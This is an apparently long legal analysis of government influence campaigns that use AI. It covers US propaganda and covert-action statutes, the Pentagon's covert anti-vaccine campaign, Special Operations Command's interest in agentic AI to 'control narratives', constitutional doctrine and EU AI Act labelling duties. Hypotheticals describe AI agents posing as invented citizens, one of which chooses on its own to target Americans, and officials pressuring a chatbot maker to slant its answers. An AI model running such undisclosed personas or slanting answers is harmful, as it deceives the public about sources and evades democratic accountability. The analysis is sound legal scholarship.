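No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have given people the same AI-made political argument with and without their own government's name on it. Such an experiment would need at least five versions: no source, an AI label, the agency's name, the name with the AI label, and the name with the position the agency wants people to adopt. It should use a disputed policy and measure how people's views change, then measure again some months later if possible. It should separate people who support the party in power from those who don't, since the agency's name may reassure the first group and alarm the second. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label to detect a difference of three points. At that rate, testing five versions on two political groups would take about 5,000 people, far fewer than took part in the Science experiments.

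A sixth version should attribute the argument to several apparently unconnected citizens, which would resemble the deception in the Thunderclap case. The experiments described here tested one chatbot or one message at a time, so they did not measure how much more persuasive a government becomes when its message appears to come from many people.

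## Can a campaign aimed at foreigners lawfully reach citizens at home?

American law lets the government do abroad much of what it forbids at home. Soldiers and intelligence officers may pose as local citizens online to influence foreigners, and the propaganda rider does not stop them because it covers only propaganda "within the United States". But Americans can also read, share and quote a post written for readers in Nairobi. Most of the other laws that deal with this spillover forbid officials to target Americans but allow messages that reach Americans by accident.

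### The Smith-Mundt Act and its 2012 amendment

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorized the State Department to tell foreign audiences about the United States. It now also covers the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the parent agency of the broadcaster Voice of America. At first, officials kept the material from Americans mostly out of caution. Congress added a ban on domestic distribution to the Act in 1972. A 1985 law barred the government's overseas information agency from distributing its programmes at home or spending money to influence opinion there.

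Adam Smith, a Democratic congressman, complained that the ban had held up an offer by Sirius satellite radio to carry emergency broadcasts in Creole after the Haiti earthquake, according to The Fulcrum's *Congress Bill Spotlight*. He said it had also stopped a Minneapolis station from replaying a Voice of America programme in Somali.

In a defence act that became law in January 2013, Congress removed the ban on distributing programmes at home but kept the ban on spending to influence public opinion in the United States. Many people have since claimed that the Obama administration legalised propaganda against Americans, but the U.S. Code, which prints the old wording beside the new, does not support this.

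The claim is also wrong about which agencies the law covers. Smith-Mundt never applied to the health department, EPA or the White House, and the amended text applies "to no other department or agency" than the State Department and the broadcasting board (now USAGM). The amendment also left the propaganda rider unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*, written while Congress was considering the change, describes the Smith-Mundt limits as additional to the general ban.

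Critics have a better point about enforcement. Anyone could check whether the government had distributed a programme at home, but the remaining rule depends on why officials spent the money. The two agencies may use any medium, even one likely to reach Americans, and may give programmes to Americans who ask for them. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text did not want the agencies to build an American audience by syndicating programmes through domestic outlets, but an official could easily deny that purpose.

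USAGM (2019) turned this purpose test into practical guidelines. Staff may pay to promote a Facebook post only if they first exclude the United States from its target locations. If they offer an app in the American app store, they should switch off its news alerts or let users opt in. If a platform pushes content to users and cannot exclude Americans, staff should not use it until the agency has reviewed it.

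These instructions are probably the best model in American law for AI tools, because they require staff to consider a distribution system's likely effects as well as the intended ones. But they mostly restrain open messages, because Voice of America broadcasts under its own name. The government's covert messages come mainly from the military and the intelligence agencies.

### Limits on the military

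Since October 2009 the Defense Department has had its own permanent version of the rider. Section 2241a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, bars the department from spending on publicity or propaganda "within the United States" unless a law specifically authorises it. The section has no test of intent and does not mention spillover.

The words "within the United States" in section 2241a presumably describe the audience, not the place of work. The military ran a secret campaign aimed at foreigners from an air force base in Tampa, Florida, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Congress can hardly have meant to ban every campaign that Americans end up reading, because that would outlaw almost every English-language campaign online, and Congress expressly approved secret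 campaigns ten years later. A lawyer could still argue that such campaigns break the law, since Congress did not require intent.

In a 2019 law, Congress affirmed the Defense Secretary's authority to run clandestine operations in "the information environment", including in places where the United States is not fighting. A Lawfare commentary noted that Congress was following its earlier approach to cyber operations. The same law created a senior adviser, whose duties are listed in the U.S. Code section *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. The adviser must set up a process to reduce the risk that Americans will see material meant only for foreigners. The military therefore has a legal duty to manage spillover but not to prevent it altogether.

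Congress wrote the clearest prohibition in December 2022. Section 398 of Title 10 bars the department from funding clandestine "military information support" operations, the current name for psychological operations, that are "designed to influence" any of the following:

- political processes in the United States
- United States policies
- the opinions of "United States persons"
- media that American organisations produce for them

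The protection for opinions is not limited to people on American soil, so it arguably covers an American living in Manila. The Pentagon must also notify the defence committees of Congress within 48 hours of starting a new plan, describing its intended audience, methods and expected cost.

The Department of Defense directive *Information Operations (IO)* (2013, revised 2017) similarly prohibits activities "directed at or intended to manipulate" opinion in the United States. The statute is the stronger protection because the department can rewrite its own directive.

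### Limits on covert action

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) governs covert action by intelligence agencies, which it defines as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The President must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees, normally before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders, and he can delay even that notice if he later explains why.

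US law bars covert action "intended to influence" American politics, public opinion, policies or media. The President cannot waive this rule, because a presidential finding may not authorise anything that breaks a statute. Again the test is intent, and the section does not cover what happens if Americans see the material anyway.

Reuters reported that President Trump authorised the CIA in 2019 to use fake online identities to turn Chinese people against their government. The Army would not need the presidential finding that the CIA needs for such a campaign, because the 2019 law classes clandestine military information operations as traditional military activity, which is outside the definition of covert action. The rule against influencing American opinion applied only to covert action, so it did not cover these operations. Section 398 later imposed nearly the same rule on the military.

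| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | How it treats spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Mundt Act, as amended | State Department and USAGM | Spending to influence American opinion | Expressly allows it |
| Section 2241a of Title 10 | Defense Department | Publicity or propaganda within the United States, with no test of intent | Does not mention it |
| Section 398 of Title 10 | Defense Department, for clandestine information operations | Operations "designed to influence" American opinion or politics | Does not mention it, though another section requires the department to reduce the risk |
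| Section 3093 of Title 50 | Any agency conducting covert action | Action "intended to influence" American opinion or politics | Does not mention it |

### What Special Operations Command asked for

U.S. Special Operations Command, which leads the military's psychological operations, wants to use AI to run influence campaigns abroad. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command sought a contractor to supply "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" to increase the scale of its campaigns. In these systems, several language models each do a different job, carrying out a series of tasks with little human direction. The command wanted to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments".

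In its document, the command argued that online debate moves too fast for military personnel to influence an audience adequately, and that a purpose-built program could let them "control narratives" in real time. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the department requires human oversight of its AI tools, and that the command's online campaigns comply with American law and "do not target the American public".

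The command will find it hard to have both speed and oversight. Having an officer read every post before it goes out causes the delay that the command wants to remove. If the officer approves only a general plan, the software decides whom to answer and what to argue, and nobody checks whether each person it answers is American. Lessard's assurance was also only about targeting, which is all that the main prohibitions cover.

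### The anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines

The U.S. military had already run a large covert campaign online without AI tools. From spring 2020 to mid-2021, it used fake accounts to spread doubt about Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in developing countries.

Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the Philippine operation. They posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". In Central Asia and the Middle East, accounts told Muslims that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them.

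At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 let commanders go ahead without the diplomats' approval. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had easily identified the accounts. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID-19 but continued into 2021. The National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages that spring, though some kept appearing through April.

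The Pentagon began an internal review in late 2021 and later withdrew parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the new policy restricts messages aimed at whole populations. An audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

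The new rules make a repeat less likely, but they don't address messages that spread from a foreign audience to Americans. Reuters found no evidence that the campaign targeted Americans. Many Filipino Americans read Tagalog, though, and a warning about vaccines could easily have reached them through relatives during the pandemic. Under the statutes' wording, reaching them would have been lawful as long as nobody intended it.

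Outsiders exposed the campaign mostly through technical traces. X linked more than 150 accounts to Tampa by their internet addresses and browser data, and Stanford researchers flagged some of the same accounts in a public report. Using AI to write the posts would not have hidden the internet addresses. The audit in effect asked for better concealment, which would make such a campaign harder to find at home as well as abroad.

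### A Kenyan economist who does not exist

Suppose Special Operations Command creates Grace, an AI persona posing as an economist in Nairobi. She writes in English, which many Kenyans read, and argues that Chinese loans will cost Kenya control of a port. An American podcaster quotes her as a local expert. Months later, a student in Ohio asks a chatbot about Chinese lending, and it replies that Kenyan economists fear losing the port. The reply doesn't mention Grace or Special Operations Command.

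This is probably lawful. Section 398 would not apply if the command designed Grace to persuade Kenyans, and section 2241a would not apply if her propaganda purpose lay in Kenya. GAO would ask whom the message was ultimately meant to reach, which would again be Kenyans. The CIA would need a finding to create her, but it could also rely on its lack of intent to influence Americans. If the State Department ran her, the Smith-Mundt Act would expressly protect it from blame for the podcast.

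The answer changes if Grace starts to seek out Americans. An AI agent told to spread her posts as widely as possible might begin replying to American accounts with many followers because those accounts spread her posts fastest. The command could say that it wanted the Americans only to pass the posts back to Kenya. But it would be trying to change their opinions so that they shared her posts. Section 398 forbids operations designed to influence the opinions of Americans, and it makes no exception for influence that serves a foreign goal. It is less clear whether the operation was "designed" to do this if the software alone chose the tactic. That defence would be weak for an officer who saw the replies in a report and let them continue.

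The chatbot is a bigger problem because its maker usually offers much the same model in both countries. If the command published pages under Grace's name so that chatbots would repeat her argument to Kenyans, it could not exclude Americans who asked the same question, whereas USAGM staff can exclude Americans when they promote a post on Facebook. In that situation, USAGM's guidelines would require staff to stop and ask for a review. Under section 398, the command's lawyers could argue that the command foresaw the effect on Americans but did not design it, and the section's wording supports that argument.

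Officials could also spread Grace's messages at home themselves. If the Pentagon's press office quoted her to American reporters as independent support for its China policy, it would be presenting its own words to Americans as those of an invented person. That would probably be covert propaganda even if the press officer thought she was real.

### Bills to restore the older ban

Republicans have tried since September 2025 to undo the Smith-Mundt amendment. That month, President Trump reposted a social media video calling for a bill in memory of Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist who had been shot dead, and Senator Mike Lee introduced one within days. *Lee Introduces Charlie Kirk Act To Ban Government Funded Propaganda*, from Lee's office, presents the bill as restoring protection against taxpayer-funded propaganda. The Fulcrum could not find any comment by Kirk on the law. Representative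 Andy Ogles introduced a House version in December, and his office accused the government of "brainwashing the American people" (Office of Rep. Andy Ogles, 2025).

The U.S. Senate's *Charlie Kirk Act* (2025) is narrower than its publicity suggests. It would again ban the domestic distribution of USAGM's programmes, with access for journalists, scholars and members of Congress, and general release after 12 years. But its rewritten ban on influencing American opinion names only USAGM. The present law also covers the State Department, so the bill would loosen the rules in that respect.

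Representative Thomas Massie's *Repeal the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2013* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) covers the State Department. It would withhold material for 20 years and then require a permanent notice identifying the government body that made it. In 2026 Massie also proposed adding the repeal to another bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to H.R. 8595, as Reported*). None of these proposals appears to have become law, and like the AI labelling bills they will lapse in early January.

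The Lee and Massie bills would both delete the current protection for incidental exposure. That could leave Voice of America unsure whether it may keep a website that Americans can visit. Neither bill would affect the White House's AI images, Homeland Security's advertisements or anything the military does.

Massie's bill would add one new limit on hidden sources abroad by barring the State Department and USAGM from addressing foreigners through unofficial social media accounts, websites or podcasts. The State Department could then no longer run Grace, but Special Operations Command still could.

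## Does the US Constitution limit government persuasion?

Congress wrote all the limits on government persuasion described so far, and a later Congress could repeal them. A constitutional limit would last longer, but the Supreme Court has found almost none. The First Amendment's Free Speech Clause stops the government from silencing people because of their opinions. Under the government speech doctrine, the clause does not require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. The clause therefore gives citizens little protection against official messages that mislead them or hide their source.

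### Monuments and flags

The government speech doctrine usually comes up when someone wants the government to carry a private message. Summum, a religious group, asked the city of Pleasant Grove, Utah, to put up a monument to its Seven Aphorisms in a public park. The park already had 11 donated displays, including a monument to the Ten Commandments. The city refused, and Summum sued. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city. It held that a permanent monument in a public park is the city's own speech even if a private donor paid for it, so the city may choose which monuments to display.

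Boston lost a similar argument at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022). The city let private groups raise flags outside City Hall but turned down Harold Shurtleff, who wanted to raise a Christian flag. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a government must be free to argue for its own programmes and policies in order to function, so it need not present every view. But Boston had exercised almost no control over which flags went up, so the flags were the speech of the people who raised them, and the city could not reject one for its religious viewpoint.

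Breyer decided who was speaking by looking at the history of that kind of expression, whom the public would take to be the speaker, and how much the government controlled the message. Justice Samuel Alito and two other justices wanted a narrower test. According to the Free Speech Center's *Shurtleff v. Boston*, they would ask whether a government "purposefully expresses a message of its own" through people authorised to speak for it, without abridging private speech. A secret government campaign could pass Alito's test, which does not depend on what the audience believes.

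Breyer's test takes more account of the audience, but it would not help a reader deceived by a government, because the government speech doctrine is a defence against somebody else's free speech claim. If a court decided that posts by 300 invented ranchers were not government speech because the ranchers looked like private citizens, the Interior Department would lose that defence, but the people who had read the posts would still need a legal claim of their own.

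### The beef advertisements

The Supreme Court came closest to addressing hidden government sources in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005). Under a 1985 law, cattle sellers pay a fee of $1 a head, and much of the money pays for advertisements such as "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." By 2005 the fee had raised more than $1 billion. Many of the advertisements ended with "Funded by America's Beef Producers" and did not mention the government.

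Some ranchers sued because they did not want to pay for the message that all beef is good. They wanted customers to prefer American grain-fed beef to imported grass-fed beef. Four years earlier the Court had struck down a nearly identical fee for mushroom advertising, but it had assumed those advertisements were private speech. The beef case therefore depended on whether the beef advertisements were the government's speech.

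Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five members of the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the advertisements were government speech. Congress had set the overall message, officials attended the meetings where the advertisements were developed, and the Agriculture Secretary had the final say over every word. Scalia held that citizens have no right to refuse to fund government speech, "whether or not the reasonable viewer would identify the speech as the government's".

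Justice David Souter, joined by Justices John Paul Stevens and Anthony Kennedy, dissented and accused the majority of approving "government deception by omission". Courts let the government spend taxpayers' money on messages those taxpayers reject because voters can remove a government whose message they dislike. Souter argued that this justification fails when the government hides its role, because voters will not know whom to blame. He thought nobody who saw a beef advertisement would suspect that it came from Washington, especially as the government's own dietary guidelines told Americans to get most of their fat from fish, nuts and vegetable oils. A taxpayer could have discovered the government's role by looking up the law, but Souter asked "what would tip off the taxpayer to look?"

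Scalia replied that Souter had cited no precedent for a duty to disclose, and that nothing in the law required the government to hide its role. His best point was that the ranchers' complaint was about having to pay for the advertisements, which did not depend on what shoppers believed. The ranchers knew who was behind the advertisements, and none of the shoppers who might have been deceived had sued.

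Souter's rule would not have helped the shoppers much either. He wanted it only for messages funded by fees on a particular group, and thought it unrealistic for courts to examine every message that general taxes pay for. General taxes would pay for the salaries and software subscription behind a covert AI campaign, so even the dissenters' rule would not protect its readers.

Scalia did accept that ranchers might have a valid claim if the public attributed the advertisements to them. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined Scalia's opinion, added that the government may not attribute an unwanted message to people against their will, whether or not they paid for it. A farmer would therefore have a strong claim against an agency that cloned her voice to praise its policy. The agency would face less constitutional risk if it invented a farmer, because no real person's voice or name would be involved.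 Farmers in general could hardly sue either, since the majority found that even the phrase "America's Beef Producers" did not clearly identify any particular producer.

### Lee on hidden sources

Lee (2005), in *Persuasion, Transparency, and Government Speech*, argued that official messages are legitimate only if the public can identify them as official. Like Souter, she began from political accountability. She added that hiding the source lets a government borrow the authority of more respected speakers and make its views look more popular than they are.

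Lee accepted that citizens have no court-enforceable right to transparent government messages, but she argued that courts should refuse the government speech defence unless a reasonable recipient would understand that the message came from the government. Suppose a city secretly ran an online forum in the name of a residents' group and deleted posts against a new road. If the people whose posts it deleted sued, the city might answer that the forum was its own speech. Under Lee's rule, that defence would fail because the city had posed as a residents' group.

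The usual objection to any limit is that a government must be able to argue for its policies to govern. That is a good reason to let the Agriculture Department promote beef, but not to let it hide its role, because it could run the same advertisements under its own name. The greater weakness of Lee's rule is that it would seldom apply, because most covert campaigns silence nobody and so give nobody a free speech claim for the government to defend against.

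### Corbin and Shiffrin on official lies

Corbin (2020), in *The Unconstitutionality of Government Propaganda*, proposed a direct ban on official lies, which she called radical. She wanted courts to treat some government speech as a violation of the Free Speech Clause. Her summary of the argument, Take Care's *The Unconstitutionality of Government Propaganda* (2020), defines propaganda as verifiably false statements of fact on matters of public interest, made knowingly or recklessly. Unlike covert propaganda, this covers statements whether or not the government signs them.

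Corbin argues that voters can consent to a government only if they know what it does. A government can damage that knowledge by censoring true information or by spreading false information. The Free Speech Clause already forbids most censorship, so she thinks it should also forbid the government from spreading false information.

She answered the main objections. One is that true speech will defeat false speech. She replied that corrections often miss the people who need them, and cited polls in which about half of Republicans wrongly believed that Donald Trump had won the popular vote in 2016. The polls show that a false belief can survive correction, but not how much of that belief came from official statements. Another objection is that any power to punish falsehood will frighten speakers or help the government punish its critics. She answered that here the government would be the defendant.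 She also thought that elections could not cure lies that mislead voters.

The objection that courts cannot police political truth is harder to answer. Corbin borrowed her test from existing free speech law, and judges already decide whether a newspaper knowingly printed a falsehood about someone. But a court that had to review a president's claims about prices or crime would soon look partisan. Corbin's narrow definition reduces this danger, but it would miss a lot, including selective facts and probably EPA's Thunderclap message, which made no checkable false claim.

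Invented people fit Corbin's theory much better. "I have ranched here for forty years" is false if the rancher does not exist, and the official who typed the prompt knows that. A judge could find this without deciding whether drilling is a good idea. Her test might also cover fake testimonials that carry the government's name, which the propaganda rider allows, such as one from a bakery owner whom a government loan never rescued.

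Shiffrin went further in *Unfit to Print* (2022), arguing that lies and culpable misrepresentations by officials about public affairs violate the Free Speech Clause whether or not anyone believes them or is harmed (quoted in *Shiffrin Versus the AI Slopocalypse*, 2026). The blog post considers whether the White House's AI images are culpable misrepresentations, without endorsing or rejecting her theory. The cartoon alligators probably are not, since nobody would mistake them for a factual claim, but the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong might be. Under Shiffrin's theory, a plaintiff would not have to prove that a lie changed anyone's mind, but would still face the problem of standing.

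### Norton and Yudof on the limits of courts

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What the Constitution Can—and Can't—Do About the Government's Lies*, Helen Norton, a constitutional scholar at the University of Colorado, argues that the government's lies violate the Constitution when they take away someone's rights as effectively as official action would. One example is a police officer who gets into a house by falsely claiming to have a search warrant. She points out that the government has no constitutional rights of its own, so it cannot claim the protection that private liars often have. She also asks about harder cases, such as a false hurricane warning that leads people to their deaths.

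Norton's approach is the easiest for courts to adopt because it resembles what they already do, but it misses most campaigns meant to change public opinion. She concedes that it is hard to trace diffuse harm to the loss of a particular right, and that "the government's most catastrophic lies may be those especially resistant to redress". She therefore also recommends remedies such as laws against specific deceptions, congressional censure and protection for whistleblowers. The public could react to the lies about Vietnam and Watergate only because people had exposed them. In an article for The Conversation, Norton recalled that public anger over the Vietnam lies contributed to Lyndon Johnson's decision not to run again in 1968, and that the Watergate cover-up helped force Richard Nixon to resign.

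Yudof, in *When Government Speaks*, had worried decades earlier that a government able to shape opinion could manufacture the majority it is supposed to answer to. He relied mainly on legislatures and on pluralism, meaning the competing voices of other institutions, and less on judges. The lawsuits over the 2026 advertisements for President Trump fit his preference for legislatures over judges. The plaintiffs in *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* claimed a violation of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, but the judge's first order relied on limits Congress had put on the money.

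### Persuasion and threats

The Constitution restricts officials much more when they threaten people than when they argue with them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easier on insurers' legal violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. It held that officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not use their official power to punish or suppress its speech, even indirectly through the companies it depends on.

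The same rule would apply to an official who asked a chatbot company to make its chatbot describe the administration's tariffs more favorably. Complaining would be lawful persuasion, but hinting that the company might be investigated if it refused could violate the company's rights, provided the chatbot's answers count as protected speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated content, partly because such content bears on democratic self-government, but it also cites scholars who doubt this.

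Schiller (2025), in *Covert Coercion*, found a gap in constitutional protection when government speech is hard to see and the line between persuasion and coercion is vague. For example, an official could privately call an AI company and urge it to make its chatbot favor tariffs. The company might comply and not want to sue an agency that regulates it or buys its products. Users would see the chatbot favor tariffs without knowing about the call.

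### Does AI make the constitutional case stronger?

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, said in The Politic's *Death by a Thousand Cuts in the AI Revolution* that the problems AI causes are "nothing really new", because political campaigns have long used deceptive material. The legal arguments about government persuasion are not new either, since the Small Business Administration was concealing its role in newspaper editorials in 1986. But AI weakens some of the replies to those arguments.

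AI does the most damage to the argument that elections are the remedy for government persuasion. That argument depends on voters eventually learning what the government said, which is less likely when a single official with a chatbot can run the whole campaign. This problem supports Lee's theory more than Corbin's, because it concerns the source of the message and not its truth.

*Government Speech and First Amendment Capture* (Corbin, 2021) attributes to scholars of earlier decades the fear that governments will drown out everyone else. AI adds less to that fear because everyone can now produce text in volume, and a farm group can generate as many posts as EPA. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment also found that hidden persuasion barely moved people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. A government gains more by inventing supporters who appear independent than by producing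 more words.

Chatbots raise a new kind of case under Corbin's theory. Her test requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, and an official may not know what a chatbot has told a particular user. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the most persuasive chatbot setups were less accurate than average. An agency that knew of such results and deployed a similar chatbot without checking its claims might well be reckless. A court would then be judging how carefully the agency had tested the system, which is more familiar work for judges than ruling on a president's speeches.

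Legal scholars do not appear to have developed a full constitutional argument against covert AI persuasion by governments in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has mostly dealt with whether private AI speech deserves protection and how far states may restrict deepfakes. The closest older work is *Government Speech 2.0*, in the Denver University Law Review, which expressed the hope that governments' growing use of new technology would push courts towards a doctrine based on real political accountability. In *Shurtleff*, the Supreme Court took a small step in that direction by keeping public perception as one factor among several.

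### The president's own accounts

When a president posts from a personal account, it can be unclear whether the post is government speech and who pays for it. *Fascist Government Speech*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, argues that Trump's words about the Capitol attack became government speech at noon on 20 January 2025, when he took office again. The Supreme Court's *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), about a city manager's Facebook page, suggests that the answer depends on the post. An official's post counts as government action only if the official had authority to speak for the government on the subject and claimed to be using it. A tariff announcement on Truth Social would probably qualify, but an attack on a primary challenger might not.

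If a post counts as government speech, the people it misleads have no claim against it under the Free Speech Clause. The UCLA essay argues that courts should revise the government speech doctrine for this reason. The doctrine exists because democratic government would not work if officials could not explain themselves, and the essay argues that speech meant to undermine democracy defeats that purpose. The objection, which Corbin also faces, is that judges would have to decide which presidential statements are undemocratic.

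The propaganda rider restricts federal spending, so whether it covers a post doesn't depend on whether the post is official or private speech. If Trump types a post himself, it is hard to identify any spending that Congress could have forbidden. If an aide on a federal salary drafts it, the rider plausibly applies, though its application to White House staff time is disputed. If Trump had paid for his television advertisements himself, as he offered to, the rider would not have covered the airtime but might still have covered the work of making them.

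The rider does not apply to a party or a group of supporters spending its own money, and the First Amendment protects that spending. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) examines the laws that 20 states have passed against false images and recordings of candidates, and finds strong protection for false political speech. A White House that wanted anonymous AI personas would therefore take less legal risk by leaving them entirely to its supporters than by having an official write even one post.

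### States and cities

The rider does not limit how states and cities spend their own money. It might apply to federal grant money that a state's press office spends, because it covers money that agencies use "indirectly", but a state could avoid the question by using state funds. The Free Speech Clause does bind states and cities, but it exempts their own speech, and Pleasant Grove relied on that exemption. In December 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted an AI video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. The Politic mentions it alongside Trump's own AI videos.

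State law has to supply the limits that the Constitution does not, and it varies. California's supreme court held in *Stanson v. Mott* (1976) that a state agency could not spend public money campaigning for a ballot measure without clear authority from the legislature. The decision concerned elections, so it would not obviously stop a state from using invented citizens to promote a new reservoir.

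Norton describes how the Mississippi State Sovereignty Commission, a state agency, used hidden persuasion in the 1950s and 1960s. To silence civil rights workers, it falsely accused them of crimes and other misconduct to their employers, friends, families and neighbours. She argues that such lies can violate the Free Speech Clause when they silence people as effectively as a law would. Today an agency could use AI to generate letters to an activist's employer from dozens of worried parents who do not exist. If the activist lost her job as a result, she would have a far stronger constitutional claim than someone who had only read the same agency's invented praise for a reservoir, because she could point to the lost job and to the speech the agency meant to punish.

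## What must European governments disclose when they publish AI-made content?

The European Union's AI Act requires governments to disclose that certain kinds of content were made by AI, but it does not generally require them to disclose that the content comes from the government. In the United States, the propaganda rider requires an agency to identify itself but not to disclose its use of AI. A European ministry could post an anonymous argument for its own pension reform, label it "AI-generated", and meet the Act's labelling rules, but the same post from an American agency would be covert propaganda.

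### Ministries as users of AI

The Act divides most duties between providers, who develop an AI system and release it under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. Both definitions include public authorities, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A ministry that generates a video with a commercial tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own chatbot is also a provider.

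The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive body interprets these duties. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On the Commission's reading, an organisation remains the deployer when contractors run the software on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. If the same reasoning applies to ministries, a ministry could pass the labelling duty to its contractor. American agencies can't shift their duty under the propaganda rider this way.

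### The duties in Article 50

The disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the official wording as amended in July 2026. Four of its duties affect government messages:

| Type of AI use | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or other system that interacts with people | Provider | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious |
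| Generated images, audio, video or text | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark that lets others detect the content as AI-made |
| A deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that software made or altered it |
| Text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that software wrote or altered it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

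Deployers must make the disclosure clear by the time people first see the content. They can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, because ordinary viewers would not notice it. If people are likely to start watching a video halfway through, the Commission expects a label later in the video as well as at the start.

### A signed fake video

Suppose an EU country's interior ministry uses its official account to post realistic AI-made footage of a crowd stoning officers outside a real courthouse. Under the American ban on covert propaganda, posting from that account would be enough disclosure. The European ministry would also have to label the footage as AI-made, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone, but viewers would not learn from the label that the riot never took place.

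The ministry could not easily avoid the ordinary labelling duty by calling the video a joke. Deployers of evidently satirical or fictional works have a lighter duty and may disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work. But the Commission requires the satire to be evident to the people who see it, and it applies the ordinary duty to videos that both inform and entertain. Homeland Security's alligators in officers' caps would probably need no label, because the Commission does not count fantastical scenes, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, as deepfakes. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would probably need one, since it looked like a news picture.

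The Act could in principle apply to the White House. It covers deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, and the Commission says this includes deployers who post deepfakes on the open internet and foresee that Europeans will see them. However, a European regulator is very unlikely to try to enforce the Act against a foreign government.

The Act's deepfake rule covers invented people less clearly than invented riots. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" persons, places or events, and Maria, the fictional baker who praised a government loan, resembles nobody in particular. The European Commission thinks it is enough that a person could plausibly exist, and it expressly includes realistic AI personas. This reading serves the rule's purpose of preventing deception but stretches the wording, so a ministry accused over an invented baker would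 have a serious argument in court. If the Commission is right, EU law requires a label on a fake testimonial that GAO's test would probably allow without one.

### Text that an official has checked

The exemption for reviewed text probably removes most government writing from the duty to label text. The duty applies to matters of public interest, which the Commission interprets to include politics, public services, health, security and the environment, so it covers nearly everything a government writes about. But ministries already work in the way the exemption describes, with a press officer drafting a release, a superior approving it and the ministry taking responsibility. If a chatbot writes the first draft and officials then check it properly, the release needs no label. One of the Commission's examples is a public safety warning that AI generates and an official approves for a civil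 protection agency.

The exemption is defensible because readers of a signed press release already know whom to hold responsible. But having an official read an article does not make it less persuasive, and the exemption covers advocacy as well as storm warnings.

To keep the exemption from becoming a formality, the Commission says the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. A spelling check, review by another AI system or a quick approval does not count, and the exemption lapses if software changes the substance after the review. These conditions matter most for large campaigns. An official can check one press release in an hour, but not 5,000 pages of questions and answers, so a ministry that published those pages unread would have to label them.

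The text rule also covers only text that a fairly large and open group of people can read, so it leaves out messages to individuals. The Commission excludes private correspondence and chatbot answers that only one user can see. A ministry could therefore use software to write a different letter to every pensioner about a proposed reform and plausibly argue that it need not label any of them, even if no official had read them.

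Under Article 50, a ministry's chatbot would only have to make clear that it is an AI. The ministry would not have to disclose what position it has told the chatbot to argue for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that disclosing that a chatbot is an AI is a weak safeguard against persuasion.

### Invented citizens online

Suppose an energy ministry sets up 300 social media accounts in the names of invented people, including a retired farmer, to build support for a new power line. The AI Act's requirements depend on whether people or AI systems write and post the messages.

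If an AI agent runs the farmer's account and replies to people by itself, its provider must have designed it to reveal that it is an AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, agents should disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The second disclosure is the closest that the EU's AI rules come to the American ban on hidden sources, but Article 50 mentions only the first, so a court might not enforce the second. The duty also falls on the provider, and if the ministry told a commercial agent to pose as a farmer, it might not count as one, because the definition covers those who release a system under their own name.

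If an official generates the posts with a chatbot and publishes them by hand, the rule on public-interest text applies instead. The Commission counts opinions as informing the public, so the farmer's praise for the power line needs an AI label unless the ministry can use the exemption for reviewed text. Using the exemption would be difficult because a reviewer who checked the facts would find that the farmer does not exist. The Commission also says that the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find, and publishing those would expose the campaign. The ministry could reply that the Act requires someone to hold editorial responsibility but does not require the ministry to publish who it is.

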